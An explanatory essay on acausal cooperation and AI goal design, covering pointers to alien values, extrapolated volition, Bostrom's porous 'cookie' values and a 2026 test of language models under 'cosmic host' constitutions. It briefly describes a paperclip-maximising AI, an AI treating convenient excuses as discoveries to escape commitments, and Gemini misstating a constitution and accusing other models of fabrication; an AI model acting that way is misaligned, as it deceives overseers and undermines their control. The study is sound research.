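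*Commenting on MSR, Part 2* proposes a simple rule of helping other values considerably when this requires little sacrifice and not harming them for a small gain. If everyone followed it, the benefits would be far smaller than full cooperation could achieve. But its author thinks the rule is good even for people who reject the acausal argument, because they have ordinary reasons to cooperate.

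## How an AI could come to reason this way

Designers could write acausal cooperation into an AI's goals. They could instead give the AI human values and a sound way of making decisions, and let it judge the case for acausal cooperation itself. Or they could align it to humanity's extrapolated volition, so that it would serve alien values only if people would want that after long reflection. All three could lead to much the same behaviour if the case is right, but the first does far more damage than the others if it is wrong.

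### Writing the compromise into the AI's goals

Someone who accepts Oesterheld's argument tries to maximize the compromise utility function, so she would want an AI that does the same. She could give the AI the values she guesses are common among distant cooperators, but her guesses may be poor. A more robust method is to give it a *pointer*, a goal that refers to the cooperators' values without listing them. The AI would search its model of the universe for agents who cooperate superrationally, work out what they want to happen far away from them, and combine those preferences.

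Oesterheld thinks pointing an AI at the values of distant cooperators would be about as hard as pointing it at human values, since in both cases the AI has to identify a group of agents, extract their goals and aggregate them. He tentatively guesses that cooperators would be easier to identify than humans, because a shorter description picks them out. But the AI has never observed a distant cooperator, so it can't check its idea of one against examples, as it can with billions of humans.

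The pointer would avoid one problem with ordinary alignment, which is that people who choose an AI's goals may think mostly about their own surroundings. The AI could then end up with goals that distant observers would not have chosen for us, even if humans and aliens want similar things for strangers.

The drawback is that if acausal cooperation doesn't work, the AI gives resources to alien values and gets nothing in return. Suppose there are 10,000 civilizations with 100 galaxies each, and each has an AI that divides its galaxies equally among all 10,000 value systems. Each AI devotes a hundredth of a galaxy to human values, which adds up to 100 galaxies, plus whatever gains the exchange creates. If only our AI does this, only a hundredth of a galaxy goes to human values.

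The pointer also picks out cooperators, and few humans are cooperators in this sense because most have never heard of the idea. Everyone else's wishes would count only to the extent that cooperators shared or cared about them. If there turned out to be no aliens, the AI would serve only the handful of humans who had accepted the argument.

A simpler goal that might have similar results is to satisfy the preferences of everyone in the universe, whether or not they cooperate. Oesterheld calls this "multiverse-wide preference utilitarianism". The moral case for it doesn't rest on acausal reasoning, but its results could be quite different from those of a compromise. If the AI counted very simple minds, their preferences might outweigh everyone else's. The AI would also give poor agents as much weight as rich ones, whereas a compromise usually weights agents by their power. Oesterheld doesn't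 expect promoting this goal to be a priority. He also thinks most people are unlikely ever to agree to the pointer, though he considers it worth studying, partly as a backup.

### Letting the AI work it out

Oesterheld suggests that the most important practical step may be to ensure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. In the example of the 10,000 civilizations, an AI with human values and sound reasoning would keep its 100 galaxies if it decided the argument was wrong.

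Such an AI could also correct details that people today can only guess, such as how strongly their choices correlate with those of aliens and which weights a compromise should use. If designers fixed the answers in advance, the AI couldn't correct any wrong guesses.

An AI has to start with some decision theory, and which one may affect where it ends up. An agent that followed causal decision theory and redesigned itself would still ignore civilizations it can't affect, and more intelligence wouldn't necessarily change its mind. It would have to be able to question its decision theory on philosophical grounds, as people do, as well as ask what it would gain by switching.

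Decision theory also doesn't supply goals. A paperclip maximizer that reasoned perfectly might find the same compromise, but it would join to get more paperclips. Our civilization's term in the weighted sum *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … would then measure paperclips. Human values would count only to the extent that other civilizations shared them or chose to help us.

We would still need to do the difficult work of loading human values, even if the AI could look up what everyone else wants and do that. If we skipped this work, civilizations that reason as we do would skip it too, and each AI would be looking to the others for goals that none of them had. Loading our own values gives the compromise part of its content, and it is some evidence that civilizations with similar values are loading theirs.

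The AI also needs human values to tell whether a compromise is worth making, because that depends on how much people care about distant places and how quickly extra galaxies stop being useful to them. Some human wishes also concern particular people on Earth, whom distant civilizations know nothing about. Only an AI on Earth can cure someone's illness, or leave her alone if she prefers.

### Extrapolated volition and the missing aliens

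In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a superintelligence should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions. He imagines a man, Fred, asking for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had developed further together. The AI acts where the resulting wishes agree and leaves options open where they don't.

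The AI extrapolates the wishes of the billions of people now alive. Yudkowsky doesn't want the programmers to count for more than anyone else. To find a fair rule, he asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid ruining the future. He would tell them to include everyone, so he follows that advice himself. This resembles superrationality because he chooses a rule for everyone in his position and makes no exception for himself.

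One could apply the same test to alien programmers. We would like them to count our wishes, but we might be satisfied if they extrapolated their own people's wishes and let those people decide how to treat us. If so, we can follow the same rule and start with humans only. Yudkowsky takes this approach to chimpanzees. The AI starts with humans, whose extrapolated volition can then determine whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

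Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives three reasons why the AI shouldn't extrapolate the volition of every sapient being in the multiverse. Many of those beings may have wishes as foreign to us as those of a parasitic wasp. Our own extrapolated volition can include them later if that is a good idea. And they aren't here to protest or withdraw their political support.

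None of these reasons is acausal. Even if the argument for acausal cooperation is sound, acausal reasons would protect aliens without a seat only if those aliens cooperate acausally and want something the AI can provide. The rest would have to rely on human kindness or on some cooperator's concern for them.

Even the cooperators would be safe only if reflective humans accepted the argument. Yudkowsky's first version of the proposal required more agreement to steer the future towards something specific than to rule something out, and it gave less weight to wishes that present-day people would struggle to understand. Using galaxies for an alien project is specific and hard to explain, so it would need very broad support, while a rule against crushing the neighbours would need less. Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules while writing, because he feared they would make it too hard for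 humanity to replace the programmers' first design.

Extrapolation could also remove the reason to cooperate. In Arbital's version, the AI works out what people would want if they knew everything it knows. If the AI knew what distant civilizations choose, the extrapolated humans would know it too, and they would lose their evidential reason to help unless they were updateless.

The acausal argument weakens Arbital's point about political support. If distant civilizations help us only when we help them, they have help to withdraw. But extrapolated humans could see this and decide to help them. If the extrapolation works well, leaving aliens out of it sacrifices little of what humans value. The outcome for the aliens, though, still depends on what humans conclude.

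Including aliens in the bargaining could be dangerous. One way to combine people's wishes is to have delegates for each group bargain, with a dictator chosen at random if they fail to agree. According to a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who really wants to hurt the others. Suppose such people have a 1% chance of becoming dictator and would create a hell 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Even if everyone else would create a good future, the expected value of not agreeing is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. The others would accept almost anything to avoid the random choice. This problem arises even with humans alone, and if aliens were included, we would know even less about whom the delegates represented.

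Seats may also be unnecessary when few people object to an idea. Arbital points out that a minority who cared strongly about animals could protect them if the majority gained little from hurting them. Similarly, a few people with strong universe-wide values might persuade the rest to use spare galaxies for a compromise, if the rest had no competing plans for them.

### Bostrom's fallback

Designers may not manage to give an AI a goal as complicated as extrapolated volition in time. One fallback is to aim only at preventing the worst outcomes, which is good according to many value systems. Oesterheld considers this worth investigating but says concrete work on it has proved difficult.

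Another approach is to build an AI that aliens can easily trade with. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) calls this the "Hail Mary" approach, after the desperate long pass in American football. The hope is that some alien AIs have values close to ours, or respect the creatures that build new AIs. If they gain some influence over our AI, they might use that influence to help us.

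In an earlier version, our AI would copy whatever alien AIs build. But it would need to know which copies were close enough. By a crude physical measure, a large man may be more like a cylinder of the same size and mass than like a small man. In another version, our AI would run whatever program alien AIs would give it if asked. It would have to find those AIs in its own model of the universe and work out how they would reply.

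Bostrom's new proposal uses a *porous value*, which concerns a huge region but takes up hardly any of its resources. For example, the AI might want at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region roughly the size of the part of the universe we can observe. A cookie could be a particular one-megabyte file. Our AI can make a cookie in its own Hubble volume but not in any other, while an alien AI could make one in its own volume using almost no resources. Our AI would therefore be willing to let alien AIs influence what it does here in exchange for cookies in their volumes.

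The porous value can be added to a main goal. Let *U*₁ measure success at the main goal and *U*₂ be the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie. Leaving out a tiny extra term, Bostrom's formula for positive *U*₁ is

*U* = *U*₁(1 + *γU*₂),

where *γ* sets the importance of cookies. Suppose the designers meant *U*₁ to be extrapolated volition but made a mistake, and the AI wants paperclips. It has 100 billion galaxies, each equally useful for paperclips, and *γ* is 0.1. If no alien AI would otherwise build a cookie, persuading 1% of them to do so multiplies *U* by 1.001. The AI would give up as many as 100 million galaxies for that.

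Only some of those galaxies would benefit humans. Bostrom supposes that alien AIs capture 1% of the gains from the trade, that 1% of these AIs have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. Multiplying 100 million by 1% three times leaves 100 galaxies, not the thousand Bostrom states, though either number would be plenty for everyone now alive.

If alignment succeeded, the porous value would do limited harm. With *γ* at 0.1, the AI would never give up more than about 9% of its galaxies for cookies, even if every alien AI built them. This limit makes the porous value much safer than a pointer to the whole compromise.

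A superintelligence must be able to guess the cookie's recipe, but human-level civilizations should not be able to find it, since they can't offer what a superintelligence can. The guess could be rough, because a superintelligence could easily make a septillion different files to be sure of including the right one. A superintelligence should also be unlikely to make the right file by accident.

Bostrom explains why human DNA fails as a recipe, even though only civilizations descended from creatures like us would know it. In a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA. A universe large enough to contain other species with our DNA will also contain species with almost any other DNA, some of which build AIs that want cookies based on theirs. An alien AI could then make a cookie from nearly any DNA and find another AI willing to trade for it, so the recipe wouldn't favour civilizations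 like ours.

Counting the cookies is also difficult. If the AI cared about the fraction of Hubble volumes with a cookie and intelligent life was extremely rare, no trade could noticeably change that fraction. If it cared about the fraction of alien AIs that build one, an alien AI could gain influence by making copies of itself. The AI could count only alien AIs that arose independently, but then each would benefit from preventing others from arising. And if many AIs wanted the same cookie, each might wait for another to build it.

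The plan also assumes that acausal trade generally leads to cooperation. Bostrom suspects that a good future may require this anyway. He considers porous values second best to extrapolated volition, though he isn't sure that extrapolated volition alone would satisfy the "contractarian" reasons for giving other civilizations some influence. One such reason is that if we do this, they may be more likely to do the same.

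### Whether to decide early

Learning about aliens can remove the evidential reason to help them, so advocates of evidential cooperation argue that people may now be able to make cooperation by future AIs more likely in ways that won't be possible later. The obvious method is to give an AI a decision theory that people have specified. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory for many years, thinks so many problems remain open that people are unlikely to solve decision theory well enough in time to trust an AI with the result. He would rather make the AI good at philosophy and let it solve decision theory before it makes any decision this important.

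Nguyen, one of the advocates, agreed with much of this and admitted that the lack of good ideas was one reason not to work on the problem full time. The field also lacks a test of whether an AI is good at philosophy. In an interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether people must solve "metaphilosophy", the question of how to make progress in philosophy, before they trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. The interview also covered whether AIs' wisdom will lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

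Dai has also described an older worry at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky developed his proposal, that an AI with a flawed decision theory might give in to an acausal threat, lose a commitment race or fail to cooperate with other AIs. On this view, people had to solve decision theory before building an AI. One critic thinks Dai makes decision theory look harder than it is. In the critic's view, the difficulty with updatelessness is choosing one's prior beliefs, which calls for a kind of moral judgement that people also need in many other areas.

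Waiting until things are clearer can reduce what two sides gain from a deal. Forethought's paper on early agreements gives an example in which the US and China share 10,000 units of resources if they make a deal. Without one, the winner of a race gets all 10,000 and the loser keeps 1. Each side values resources logarithmically, so if each has a 50% chance of winning, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal only has to give each side more than that, which leaves 9,800 units to divide. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, it needs about 3,981 units and the other needs about 2.5, which leaves roughly 6,016.

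Suppose the two sides start at 50% and will soon learn which of them has the 90% chance. Either way, the gains from a deal will fall from 9,800 to 6,016. Forethought shows that in this model the expected gains never grow as the sides learn more. Since both can foresee the loss, they can both do better by agreeing before they find out.

Distant civilizations are in a similar position if they don't yet know their relative power. But Forethought's example involves people and states that can inspect each other and enforce contracts. Civilizations that never meet can do neither, so the example supports early acausal commitments only by analogy.

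Forethought also worries that people will bind themselves before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the nation's wealth, and most people quickly sold them for trivial sums. To limit such mistakes, a society could cap the share of future resources that anyone can promise, perhaps at 10%. The parties could also let a future AI cancel a deal if they had reasoned poorly given what they could have known, but not if they had only been unlucky.

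An AI's designers could borrow both ideas. They might let it commit a small share of its galaxies to alien values and withdraw if the decision theory behind the commitment turned out to be wrong. Learning that aliens weren't helping would not release it from the commitment. More generally, an agent with *open-minded updatelessness* is updateless but revises its plan when it better understands what makes a plan best in advance. Proponents warn that without this flexibility, AIs could lock in policies that others can exploit, or that are disastrously incompatible with one another. But it is hard to tell a philosophical discovery from a convenient excuse, and an AI that wants its galaxies back has a motive to treat an excuse as a discovery.

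### What language models did with the idea

In March 2026, a researcher tested whether language models would favour the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host if given a constitution (a document describing an AI's values and priorities) that encouraged it. The researcher began with a 37-clause imitation of an early constitution from the AI company Anthropic. Six simulated delegates with different ethical outlooks proposed amendments, and the researcher had a model combine them into a single document. One version set credence in the cosmic host at 90%, and another set it at 10%.

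The models then faced 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, they ranked an answer that put human welfare first, one that put reducing suffering first, and one that followed cosmic norms. Most models went through the scenarios three times. With no constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked the cosmic answer first 18% of the time. This rose by 17 percentage points with the 90% constitution and fell by 15 points with the 10% constitution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started at 7% and rose by only 3 points with the 90% constitution.

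The researcher also wrote a constitution that left out aliens, simulations and special protection for humans. It contained only instructions to reason about policies, such as by considering what would happen if every similar agent followed the same rule. This constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's cosmic answers by 25 points, more than the constitution about the cosmic host did. This test was the closest the experiment came to giving an AI a decision theory and letting it draw its own conclusions.

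But the two constitutions also differed in that only the one about the cosmic host put preventing severe suffering above everything else. In a scenario called "Empathy Engine", following cosmic norms meant letting trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models that had chosen the cosmic answer without a constitution switched to reducing suffering once they had read the 90% version. Some of Gemini's extra 8 points may therefore come from the missing rule about suffering.

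To see whether the models were following the decision theory, the researcher gave them a 2024 question set by Oesterheld and colleagues on Newcomb-like problems. The questions test whether a model understands such problems and whether it prefers EDT to CDT. The table shows the change in percentage points when the models had the 90% constitution.

| Model | Cosmic answers in the scenarios | Preference for EDT |
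|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | more than +17 | +20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +4 | +12 |
| GPT-5.1 | fell | +6 |

Gemini changed most on both measures, which fits the idea that it was responding to the decision theory. But the constitution itself contains that kind of reasoning, so a model could move towards EDT simply by adopting the document's point of view. Accepting a decision theory doesn't commit a model or a person to serving aliens. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, moved noticeably towards EDT but hardly at all towards cosmic norms.

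The open models' results were harder to interpret. The 90% constitution made one version of OLMo 3.1 choose the cosmic answer 7 points more often, but moved it towards CDT. Another version gave so many confused or unfinished answers to the Newcomb-like questions that its results meant little.

Three runs of 30 scenarios produce only 90 answers, so a change of 3 points is about three answers. If all 90 were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of 6 or 7 points between two conditions. Gemini's 17-point difference looks more substantial, but even with the 90% constitution, Gemini put the cosmic answer last 53% of the time.

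The models were also unreliable in long discussions of the idea. In one conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the researcher asked one to be slightly more sympathetic to the cosmic host than the other, and within about 24 turns the sympathetic copy had given in to the critical one. In a panel discussion, Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly claimed that the credence in a constitution was 90% when it was 10%. When the other models quoted the text, it accused them of making it up. The researcher could no longer reproduce this by late March.

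Language models also wrote the scenarios and helped write the constitutions, so the test partly measures how models respond to each other's writing. The models read the constitutions only in a prompt, and training on them could have had quite different effects. The researcher suggests repeating the test with a constitution of the same length and structure whose decision theory makes no sense. If Gemini's answers shifted just as much, they would provide little evidence about acausal reasoning.

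A partial repeat on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro that month, gave mixed results. The newer model chose cosmic norms less often to begin with. The 90% constitution raised that share by only 12 points, but the constitution about policies still raised it by 26. Stronger models have since replaced all the models tested, so the figures describe the models of early 2026.
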